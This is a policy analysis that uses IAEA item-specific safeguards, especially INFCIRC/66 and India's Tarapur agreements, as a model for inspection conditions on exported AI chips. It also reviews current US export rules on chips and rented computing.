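# Item-specific nuclear safeguards as a model for conditions on exported AI chips

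## Safeguards on supplied nuclear items, and the question about AI chips

Item-specific safeguards are checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out on particular nuclear items in a country, such as one reactor or one consignment of fuel. They cover the items named in an agreement and the nuclear material those items produce, but not the rest of the country's nuclear programme. They usually begin with a purchase, when the state exporting the reactor or fuel makes inspection a condition of the sale. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires most countries to open all their peaceful nuclear work to the IAEA, but inspectors visit some plants in these three countries under item-specific agreements. These agreements draw on rules in the IAEA document INFCIRC/66, last revised in 1968.

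The chips used to build advanced AI systems raise a comparable problem. A few firms make them and governments license their export, but no treaty gives anyone a general right to inspect what a country does with AI, and some governments would probably refuse such a treaty. A seller might still obtain a narrower right to inspect, covering the chips it sells or the computing power it rents out, by writing it into the terms of the deal. Whether the nuclear arrangement can serve as a model depends on how it works in detail and how closely a chip resembles a reactor.

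### Reactor fuel, weapon material and the IAEA

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and civil nuclear work can help a state obtain either. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment plants raise that share, typically to a few per cent for a power reactor and around 90 per cent for a weapon, and the same kind of centrifuge can do both. Some research reactors have run on fuel that was already weapon-grade. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), a technical study for its member states, lists a small Israeli reactor that used uranium enriched to 93 per cent.

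While a reactor runs, neutrons turn some of the ordinary uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which a chemical process called reprocessing can later separate from the spent fuel. A country that buys a reactor to make electricity therefore also acquires a source of weapon material, though it must still reprocess the fuel to extract it. The opening paragraph of INFCIRC/66, reprinted in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describes peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of material for weapons.

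The IAEA is charged with both promoting and controlling nuclear energy. This dual role goes back to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations in December 1953, in which he offered to spread the peaceful uses of American nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The agency calls the control side "safeguards". The operator of a plant keeps accounts of the nuclear material it holds, and the state reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they count and measure on site, while cameras and seals cover the time between visits. The 1989 study gives the aim as timely detection of any diversion of a significant quantity of material to weapons or unknown purposes, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors can make it likely that other governments find out about a diversion in time to react, but they have no power to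 stop a government from taking the material.

The IAEA does this large job with a modest staff. In one issue of its Bulletin, it counted around 870 people in its Department of Safeguards, about 275 of them inspectors. By its count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

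Safeguards require the consent of the state concerned. The IAEA explained in 1989 that its founding statute gives it no right of entry, and that joining the agency does not commit a government to safeguards. The government has to sign a separate safeguards agreement. Anyone who wants inspections therefore needs a way to induce governments to sign. In nuclear diplomacy, the two main inducements have been membership of a treaty and the purchase of something the government wants.

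### Comprehensive and item-specific agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires each of those other members to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) so that the agency can verify the promise. Klein and Patrick describe the treaty as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons forgo them, and states that have them commit to pursuing disarmament and sharing peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes up their account in a discussion of AI governance.

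The comprehensive agreements under Article III cover all nuclear material in peaceful use in a country, whoever supplied it. According to *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), 178 states had brought one into force by September 2021. The five weapon states have no comparable obligation, but they have volunteered some of their civil facilities, and the IAEA chooses among them for safeguards.

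Suppose a country runs two reactors of the same size. It bought one from a foreign supplier who insisted on safeguards, and its own engineers built the other and fuel it with local uranium. Under an item-specific agreement, inspectors check the imported reactor's fuel and track the plutonium that forms there. They do not inspect the home-built reactor, and the country breaks no safeguards rule if it uses that reactor to make plutonium for bombs. If the country had joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, it would have had to declare both reactors and admit inspectors to both, and building a third in secret would itself be a violation.

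Israel's entry in the IAEA's 1989 list is close to this example. The agency applied safeguards to IRR-1, a 5-megawatt research reactor, and to heavy water that the United States had supplied. It applied none to IRR-2, a 26-megawatt reactor at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre, which used heavy water so that it could run on natural uranium.

Item-specific safeguards agreements are stricter than comprehensive ones in one respect. A state with an INFCIRC/66 agreement undertakes not to use the listed items to further any military purpose, which the IAEA interprets as excluding even non-explosive uses. Comprehensive agreements verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons or other explosive devices, so a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may in principle use nuclear fuel to power a submarine. A seller can therefore require more of a buyer for a few items than the treaty requires of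 its members for everything they own. This matters for chips because a supplier might care about many military uses that fall far short of a weapon.

India, Israel and Pakistan are the only three states where the IAEA now applies safeguards under item-specific agreements. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) counts the facilities that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material at the end of 2022. There were sixteen in India (including eleven power reactors), nine in Pakistan and one research reactor in Israel. India's agreement is specific to India, which has listed the facilities it classes as civilian under it. All three states have nuclear weapons programmes outside the inspected facilities, though Israel has never confirmed its own.

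The IAEA's annual findings for these three states cover only the items under safeguards. For 2022 it concluded that the items "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities", and it reached the same kind of conclusion for 2024. Under comprehensive agreements, the agency also assesses whether a state has undeclared nuclear material or activities. This can take years, and the IAEA was still working on it for 61 states when it reported on 2024.

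### AI chips, data centres and cloud computing

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips. American export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses such chips with their power supply, cooling and network connections.

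Developers produce an AI model through a training run, in which thousands of connected chips or more process a large body of text, images or other data for weeks or months. The chips adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs its task well. The finished product is a file containing those weights. Using the model to answer users' questions, called inference, also requires chips, often the same ones used for training.

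A developer does not need to own any of this hardware. Cloud computing companies keep chips in their own data centres and rent out time on them over the network, so a firm in one country can train a model on chips in another without any chip crossing a border. Export control specialists call this remote access. It has no real counterpart in the nuclear trade, where a customer who wants a reactor's plutonium has to take delivery of heavy, radioactive material.

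Chips look promising for safeguards partly because they resemble nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four similarities: both have civil and military uses, require heavy investment, come in quantities that inspectors can count, and pass through a supply chain with few producers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium. They suggest that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre much as they track uranium, using unique identifiers, tamper-proofing and inspections. The chip trade is easier to control in one respect, because some steps in it depend on a single company.

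Exporting governments can also already attach conditions when they license chip exports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that licenses chip exports, announced that it would review sales to China and Macau of chips below a TPP of 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, provided that the exporter meets certain conditions. BIS said those conditions protect national security.

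The centrifuge comparison also shows where the analogy weakens. An inspector can count and seal the fuel rods that hold a reactor's plutonium, but the owner of a trained model can copy the file and send it abroad without moving any chips. A chip also bears no visible marks of its use, and the same machine can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory on the same day. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools, many of which rely on measuring nuclear material. She rated a shared database of published information, which requires no access to anyone's territory, as the most feasible for AI. She gave a low rating to an itemised list of the hardware in a data centre, the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting among her main examples, because it requires a central verification body and none exists.

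### Inspection as a term of sale

A general treaty could create such a body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft aimed at AI systems far more capable than people. Its members would accept continuous on-site verification of how chips are used at declared computing clusters, and would have to switch off hardware that the treaty's technical body could not adequately verify. These terms are the AI counterpart of comprehensive safeguards, and more intrusive in places. But governments can decline to sign, as they have been able to do with the NPT since 1968. A government that sees AI as the basis of its future military strength has much the same motive to decline as India, Pakistan and Israel had.

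A condition of sale would be narrower, because the buyer would admit inspectors only to the chips it had bought, for as long as it used them. The inspectors would count the chips, confirm where they were and perhaps examine what ran on them. Chips that the country made itself or bought elsewhere would not be covered, like the home-built reactor in the example. Such a deal is worthwhile only if the buyer wants the chips enough to accept inspections and cannot get equivalent ones elsewhere without them. It must also give the supplier knowledge that it could not get more easily by other means, which is harder to judge in advance.

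Chip technology gives sellers a means of control that reactor sellers lack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that report their location and stop working unless the supplier periodically authorises them. A supplier that rents out computing has even more control, because it keeps the hardware and can end the service at any time. However, governments have a weaker legal basis for imposing conditions on rented computing than on chips that need an export licence. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat cloud access as something that American export rules might come to regulate.

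The two systems also differ in who inspects. Avellar and Grunewald assign the checks to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporting company or private auditors whom the bureau would accredit, all of whom answer to the supplier's side. A buyer of nuclear equipment admits the IAEA, an international agency of which it is normally a member, and INFCIRC/66 binds the agency's staff to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It is an open question whether a government that would turn away an American official at its data centres would let in a more neutral inspector. The IAEA does not run export controls, however. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that states apply those, alone or through groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that an equivalent for computing power would likewise depend on coordinated action by states.

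No published study appears to compare INFCIRC/66 itself with the export rules for chips. Krawec does not cover the different types of safeguards agreement. The nearest proposals borrow from other parts of the nuclear order. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts Eisenhower's offer into a programme of safety regulation, shared benefits and non-proliferation. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would tie large chip exports to a state's compliance with a new agency's safeguards, which follows the comprehensive model. Two other proposals are closer to a condition of sale but do not use the nuclear precedent. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would replace blanket bans with licence terms, and CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends conditional licences as a reward for building security features into chips. The comparison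 therefore has to combine the literature on nuclear safeguards with the literature on controlling computing power.

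## How a nuclear supply deal creates an inspection right, and how the right ends

An exporting government cannot send IAEA inspectors into a foreign plant just by writing a condition into a sales contract, because the buyer's government has to consent. INFCIRC/66, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), provides the standard terms for the agreement that records this consent. Under paragraph 4, each term takes legal effect only when a safeguards agreement that copies it or refers to it enters into force.

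India's safeguards agreements use INFCIRC/66 in two ways. The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994), which covers the Tarapur nuclear power station near Mumbai, commits the agency to "the principles set forth in paragraphs 9 through 14" of INFCIRC/66 without repeating them. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), which covers civilian plants, copies many clauses almost word for word. Paragraph 16 of INFCIRC/66 describes continued safeguards on the plutonium that supplied items produce only as "desirable", but the 2009 agreement requires them.

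The Board of Governors, the committee of member governments that directs the IAEA, decides which provisions suit a particular deal. Under paragraph 17 it considers the form and amount of the assistance, the character of the project and how far the assistance could serve a military purpose. Once an agreement is in force, later changes to the standard terms do not automatically alter it. Agreements that adopted the IAEA's first rulebook, of 1961, stay on their old terms unless every state party asks for the new ones. The IAEA's remedy for expiring agreements did not automatically cover Tarapur because it came two years after that agreement took effect.

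### Three routes to an inspection right

Paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/66 gives three ways in which the IAEA can come to inspect an item. One is through an IAEA project whose agreement provides for safeguards, where the agency supplies the item or arranges for a member to supply it. According to the IAEA's 1989 study of the Middle East, Argentina agreed to supply Iran with fuel for a research reactor under a project agreement.

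Two governments may also make a deal between themselves and ask the IAEA to inspect. All parties to the deal must make the request, and the IAEA must then conclude a safeguards agreement with the state where it will inspect. A seller therefore cannot bring the agency in over the buyer's objection. The agency can also refuse, because under paragraph 5 it takes on inspections for a bilateral deal only if the deal's safeguards are essentially consistent with INFCIRC/66.

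The remaining route is for a state to submit some of its own nuclear activities to inspection. The Americans proposed this when governments were drafting the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty. David Fischer, a former Assistant Director General of the agency, recalled in *Safeguards* that most of his colleagues thought the idea naive and wondered, "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" The provision later became the legal basis for inspecting NPT members.

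For states outside the treaty, submission is often not fully voluntary. The IAEA noted in 1989 that a state could submit a plant it had built on its own, but that the submitted items had usually come from a foreign supplier under a cooperation agreement. India's 2009 agreement describes the submission of its civilian plants as a voluntary and sovereign decision, but the preamble also makes access to the international fuel market "an essential basis" of India's consent, so India was still accepting inspection in order to buy fuel.

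Whichever route applies, paragraph 82 defines a safeguards agreement as one in which at least one state undertakes that certain items will not serve any military purpose, and the IAEA gains the right to observe whether the state keeps its word. Without that right, the undertaking would be an ordinary end-use promise of the kind arms exporters have long collected from their customers.

The phrase "military purpose" left some doubt about whether it covered nuclear explosions for civil engineering. In February 1975, nine months after India had tested a device that it called peaceful, the IAEA's Director General told the Board that the undertaking covered nuclear explosives of any kind. Many later agreements put this in writing. In its first safeguards agreement for Tarapur, in 1971, India promised only not to use the items for military purposes. In the 1994 agreement, it also promised not to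 use them to make any nuclear explosive device. A comparable undertaking for AI chips would probably run into more borderline uses, since almost any computing task can have a military customer.

### The Tarapur agreement

The United States and India made their deal for the Tarapur nuclear power station in August 1963. Their cooperation agreement and the safeguards agreement that followed it both appear in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). The station has two General Electric boiling-water reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. India agreed to buy all the enriched uranium for them from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which agreed to sell it up to a net total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. India could run the station only on this fuel or on material produced from it, and could not hold more than a full load plus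 a working reserve.

Under Article VI of the 1963 agreement, American officials had full access to the station and to any other Indian plant while it was handling Tarapur fuel. They could take their own measurements, and could see other places, data and people as far as this was relevant. The two governments agreed from the start that they would ask the IAEA to take over at a suitable time. India could postpone this until the station had reached "reliable full-power operation", which the agreement defined as one year after its first hundred hours of continuous running at full power. The three-party agreement came into force on 27 January 1971, with these main promises:

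- India agreed not to use any of the supplied material or equipment to further a military purpose while the agreement covered it (section 1).
- The United States made the same promise, because it had the right to buy surplus plutonium from Tarapur and might end up holding some (section 2).
- The IAEA agreed to carry out the inspection provisions of the 1963 deal in India, and also in the United States for any Tarapur plutonium that arrived there (section 3).

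Section 4 then suspended the American right to inspect the same items, and Section 12 gave the IAEA the inspection rights that the United States had held under Article VI. The agency's powers at Tarapur in 1971 thus came from a commercial agreement between two governments, and that agreement had to meet the standard in INFCIRC/66. India's other guarantees to the United States remained in place, including a promise not to pass the equipment to anyone outside India without American consent. India therefore owed overlapping promises to the United States and the IAEA, but only the IAEA checked them on site.

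The agreement initially covered the two reactors, 598 fuel elements holding about 83 tonnes of uranium, and 68 detector assemblies containing four grams of highly enriched uranium in total, all listed in an annex. The two governments had to notify the IAEA jointly of each new shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival in India, and the agency had 30 days to reply whether it could apply safeguards. Joint notice is useful because a buyer who wanted to leave an item off the list would need the seller's help. The same system could work for exported chips, listed by serial number.

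India and the United States disagreed about why the reactors were on the list. India stated in Article VI that it accepted safeguards on the equipment only because the station would run entirely on American fuel, so safeguards on the fuel would cover the reactors anyway. The disagreement had no practical effect while the agreement lasted, but it mattered for what remained under inspection after the agreement expired.

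### What the recipient gets in return

Paragraphs 9 to 14 of INFCIRC/66 address governments' fears that foreign inspectors will interfere with their plants, take their secrets or look beyond what they agreed to show. The IAEA has to apply safeguards in a way that avoids hampering the state's economic or technical development and fits prudent management of the plant. It has to consult the state about how it applies the rules. It cannot ask a state to stop building or operating a plant unless the Board explicitly decides so, which leaves that decision to a body of governments rather than individual inspectors.

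Under paragraph 47, the agency must keep the number, length and intensity of its inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require, even where the agreement authorises more. A separate table sets the upper limit for each plant. Inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff to carry out particular operations.

Strict rules limit what inspectors and the agency can disclose. Inspectors may pass on a commercial secret only to the Director General and to staff he authorises because their safeguards work requires it. Under paragraph 14, the agency may not give what it learns to any other state, with narrow exceptions. It can give the Board specific details as far as safeguards require, and the Board can decide to publish summary lists of the items under safeguards. Any further disclosure needs the consent of the states directly concerned. Under the 1971 agreement for Tarapur,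 almost any disclosure outside the agency requires the consent of the government the information relates to.

A supplier that makes these inspections a condition of sale therefore gives up direct knowledge of what the inspectors find. The United States sits on the Board and can learn there of a suspected breach, but as the seller of the reactors it had no right to the inspectors' notes. Under the proposals to have American officials, exporters or accredited auditors check AI chips, the seller's side would instead collect the information itself. A buyer who feared commercial espionage would have good reason to prefer the nuclear arrangement, but a supplier that mainly wanted intelligence about foreign AI work would have little reason to offer it.

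India's 2009 agreement repeats the rule against hampering development and adds that safeguards must not interfere with India's use of material, equipment or technology that it produced or acquired independently of the agreement. This protects the plants outside the agreement, including the military ones. Other buyers who refuse general obligations would probably want a similar clause.

### How the obligation ends

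Under paragraph 26 of INFCIRC/66, the simplest way for nuclear material to leave safeguards is to return to the state that originally supplied it. If the fuel comes back unused, safeguards end. Fuel that has been in a reactor contains plutonium and is classed as "improved", so its return ends safeguards only after the plutonium has been separated out or has itself been released from safeguards. This prevents a buyer and a seller from ending safeguards on the plutonium by shipping it back with the fuel. It also helps explain why the IAEA's duties at Tarapur extended to plutonium that might reach the United States.

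Material that came under safeguards only because it was used in a safeguarded plant can leave safeguards once the operator has removed it from the plant and dealt with any plutonium in the same way. Safeguards also end when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, can no longer practicably be recovered, or is too diluted to use in any relevant nuclear activity. A state can substitute equivalent material for the original, and can agree with the IAEA on terms for releasing uranium for non-nuclear uses such as alloys or ceramics.

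Under paragraph 28, a state may not send safeguarded material out of its jurisdiction until the IAEA is satisfied about what will happen to it at its destination. The material may go back to its supplier. Otherwise, the IAEA must normally have arranged to safeguard it in the new country or accepted another safeguards system there as comparable. Material sent to a country with another accepted system is removed from the first country's list, but under paragraph 26(e) it comes back under IAEA safeguards if it returns.

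Most of this could carry over to chips. An owner can return a chip, destroy it or sell it abroad under conditions that follow it, and a missing chip is easier to define than a missing gram of plutonium in a pipe. The rule on dilution would be harder to adapt. Uranium diluted beyond use stays that way until someone enriches it again, which is hard and conspicuous. Whether an old chip is still relevant depends on what other chips can do and on how many old ones the owner has connected. An agreement for chips would therefore need a revisable rule for when old chips are released from its conditions, and buyers and sellers would have opposite interests in revising it.

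### The gap left by expiry

Under paragraph 26(f), safeguards on material also end when the conditions in the safeguards agreement cease to apply, "by expiration of the agreement or otherwise", even if nothing has happened to the material itself.

The Tarapur agreement shows how a buyer could wait until inspection rights expired. The 1963 cooperation agreement had a term of thirty years, and under section 27 of the 1971 agreement, IAEA safeguards lasted only as long as the cooperation agreement did. India, the United States or the IAEA could also end them earlier on six months' notice. If India had done that, the American inspection rights would presumably have revived, because section 4 suspended them only for items under the IAEA's agreement. Once the cooperation agreement expired, there would be no American right left to revive. Reactors can run for much longer than thirty years, and plutonium-239,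 the isotope that weapon designers want, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

In August 1973 the IAEA's Director General proposed a remedy to the Board in a short memorandum, GOV/1621. The text stayed obscure for decades. The Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan put it online in *Gov/1621* (2008) because India's new safeguards agreement relied on it. He took the text from the appendix of a 1985 book. The IAEA confirmed in its 1989 study that the Board had agreed to the proposal in 1973, and India's 2009 agreement cites the memorandum with the date 20 August 1973.

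Under the memorandum, the duration of an agreement should depend on how long the recipient state actually uses the supplied items. If the agreement ends, its rights and duties should continue to apply to the supplied nuclear material, and to material produced using supplied items, until the IAEA releases that material under paragraph 26 or 27.

Each item goes on an inventory when it arrives. If the agreement expires or is ended by notice, no new items are added, but those already listed stay under safeguards. Nuclear material comes off the inventory under the rules already described. Equipment comes off if the state returns it, transfers it to another country under safeguards, or can show that it is consumed, irrecoverable or no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. The agreement stops operating only when the inventory is empty.

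The memorandum applied to agreements that the IAEA would conclude from then on, so it did not cover Tarapur's safeguards agreement, which dated from 1971. The cooperation agreement expired as scheduled on 24 October 1993, and Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, wrote to India's ambassador that the safeguards agreement had expired with it. His letter appears in the IAEA's *Accord avec le Gouvernement indien relatif à l'application de garanties* (1994), the French edition of the new safeguards agreement. In August 1993, India had told the agency that it planned to run the station for many more years, reprocess the spent fuel and use the recovered plutonium as fuel in the reactors. It also offered to continue safeguards on the nuclear material voluntarily.

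The IAEA and India kept the old provisions in force through two exchanges of letters, first until the end of December 1993 and then until 1 March 1994, when the new agreement took effect. Following the 1973 formula, the new agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item, unless both parties agree to end it sooner. Later that year, India proposed placing fuel from another supplier under the same agreement, according to an August 1994 letter from the IAEA (1994).

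Inspections at Tarapur thus continued only because India chose to allow them, and on somewhat narrower terms. The 1971 list named the two reactors, whereas the 1994 list covers nuclear material, and covers a plant only while it holds some of that material. On that wording, a reactor would fall outside the agreement once India had removed all safeguarded material from it. This is close to the position India recorded in 1963, when it insisted that safeguards applied to the fuel.

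The inspection right for exported chips should be tied to the hardware rather than to the length of the supply contract. If inspections ended with the contract, the gap would be smaller than for a reactor, because AI chips lose most of their commercial value within years. But a buyer who knows the date on which inspections stop can plan for it. Permanent terms can also lead a buyer to expect something in return. In the 2009 agreement, India accepted the 1973 rule on termination and stated its expectation of "reliable, uninterrupted and continuous access" to foreign fuel. It added that it may take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if the supply fails, without specifying in that passage what they would be. A chip buyer facing permanent inspection could fairly ask for a comparable assurance about spare parts, software updates and future generations of chips.

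### Breach, and the problem of taking a reactor back

Paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/66 refers to Articles XII.A.7 and XII.C of the IAEA's Statute for handling breaches. The Board first calls on the state to correct the breach, and reports it to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of the materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's rights and privileges as a member. These last measures appear in the English text of the Statute printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt (1974).

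None of these measures stops a government that is determined to continue. The Tarapur agreement adds a strange one, which lets the Board release the IAEA from its duty to apply safeguards there. The agency would then withdraw both its inspectors and its assurance that the material was in peaceful use.

The supplier had a stronger right on paper. If India broke its guarantees and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, Article VI of the 1963 agreement allowed the United States to end the deal and require the return of the equipment and the safeguarded nuclear material. But by the time a breach is likely, the reactor is radioactive and enclosed in concrete, which makes it hard to return, and part of the country depends on its electricity. The negotiators accounted for this dependence in another clause, which let either side withdraw if the two could not agree on the IAEA's role.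 It required enough notice for India to find another source of power, and compensation for any nuclear material it sent back.

Even the fuel was hard to move. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney, 2010), an analyst's commentary, spent fuel of American origin had been accumulating at Tarapur for nearly forty years. Spent fuel is dangerous to transport and expensive to store, and a supplier that demands it back must find somewhere to put it. The practical sanction was to stop sending fresh fuel, which the United States eventually did.

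Chips would be easier to recover because technicians can remove a rack of servers without heavy shielding, but an owner who refused to hand them over would be as hard to compel as the owner of a reactor. A supplier that could disable the chips remotely would not have to recover them, but it could not get back a model the customer had already trained.

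## The conditions the United States now attaches to AI chips and rented computing

American controls on AI chips don't depend on an agreement with the importing country, whereas India and the United States had to sign one before anyone could inspect Tarapur. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate items subject to American jurisdiction, and an item can keep that status after it leaves the country. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change a chip's user or use within a single foreign country. A Malaysian firm that sells its H100s to an Indonesian one may therefore need an American licence, even if no American takes part in the sale.

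Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so the United States also uses its foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over certain chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS kept the worldwide version of that rule when it revised its controls in November 2026. According to a summary in National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made chip covered by the rule remains covered when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

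The obligations the United States attaches to an exported chip follow the chip, much as safeguards follow nuclear material. But US jurisdiction over the chip does not give American officials the right to enter the building where it is kept.

### End-use checks

BIS carries out its inspections through end-use checks. Before granting a licence, officials may visit the prospective buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. After shipment, they may visit again to see whether the goods are at the location specified in the licence. Export control officers posted to American embassies do much of this work, and they need the host government's permission. In a typical recent year, BIS completes over a thousand checks across all controlled products, from machine tools to aircraft parts. That is well below the number of inspections the IAEA carries out each year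 for nuclear items alone.

In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy for governments that block these visits. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS moves to put the company on its Unverified List, which bars it from using licence exceptions. After another 60 days without a check, BIS moves to put the company on the Entity List, where it needs a licence for most American goods and will usually be refused one. Within months, BIS had completed checks on about two dozen Chinese companies and removed them from the Unverified List, and had moved several Russian companies to the Entity List.

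The policy gives BIS leverage over governments that have not consented to entry. They can still refuse, but their companies then lose access to American goods. INFCIRC/66 has no equivalent penalty. The strength of the threat depends on how much a company needs American products.

### The January 2026 terms for sales to China

When BIS opened case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, it also set a limit on memory bandwidth, 6,500 gigabytes a second, alongside the limit on TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify several things before an application qualifies:

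- American customers will not wait longer for the same product, and the exports will not take up foundry capacity needed for American orders of similar or better chips.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The sale breaks no rule on prohibited or military users.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
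- An independent laboratory will test each shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The applicant also has to list the remote users who are in, or whose parent companies are headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

Two of these terms protect American buyers and have nothing to do with what happens in China. If American customers had received 200,000 units of a chip, for instance, Chinese buyers could receive up to 100,000 in total. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. Nuclear suppliers have little reason to cap a customer's fuel at half of their own consumption.

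The laboratory test is the only independent inspection specified in the terms. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the deal. It confirms that the chips perform as the application describes, and may do so by testing a representative sample of a batch. This guards against an exporter shipping more powerful chips than its licence allows. IAEA inspectors are mainly interested in what happens after delivery, when the laboratory's work is over.

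The exporter makes the promise, not the Chinese government. Nvidia, for example, certifies that a data centre in Shanghai will screen its customers. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It expects the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, few enough to examine individually on paper, but visiting a site in China would still depend on Chinese officials.

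The relaxed review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for the same chip if it is reexported from a third country, or if a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary orders it. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that such subsidiaries still need a licence, a requirement dating from November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026). A Chinese firm could therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

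### Trusted data centres, government assurances and the Gulf

The United States has also tried arrangements that come closer to a trade, in which buyers accept inspection in return for access. In 2024 it extended its Validated End User programme to data centres. The programme lets approved foreign companies receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes the aim as quick and reliable exports to "preapproved trusted end users". The new authorisation kept much of the existing programme's framework, which requires companies to accept on-site reviews by American officials.

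In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the tiers, the control on weights and the validated data-centre programme, but the general Validated End User programme remains.

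A draft from March 2026 would have tied large chip orders to assurances from the buyer's government and to site visits. Those are the two main elements of an item-specific safeguards agreement, except that American officials would have taken the IAEA's place. The November rule gives the buyer's government a smaller role. When BIS considers certain exports to countries where it fears diversion, it weighs how well the country's export controls work and how closely the country's officials cooperate on enforcement.

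The Gulf deals include assurances from governments. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership in May 2025, the White House said the Emirates had committed to align their national security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion. That November, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The announcement described those requirements only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include a right of inspection.

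The Emirates' position under the November rule is also uncertain. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a new licence requirement for the country, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities. Other law firms' summaries list five newly controlled countries, and the Emirates is not one of them.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. BIS targeted this trade with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. It is accepting comments until mid-January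 2027.

The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. The term is used here for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

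The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000, summed over all the chips involved. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s or H200s would pass it, as would 334 of Nvidia's later B200s or four of its most recent large racks. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt before cooling and networking, a small installation by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

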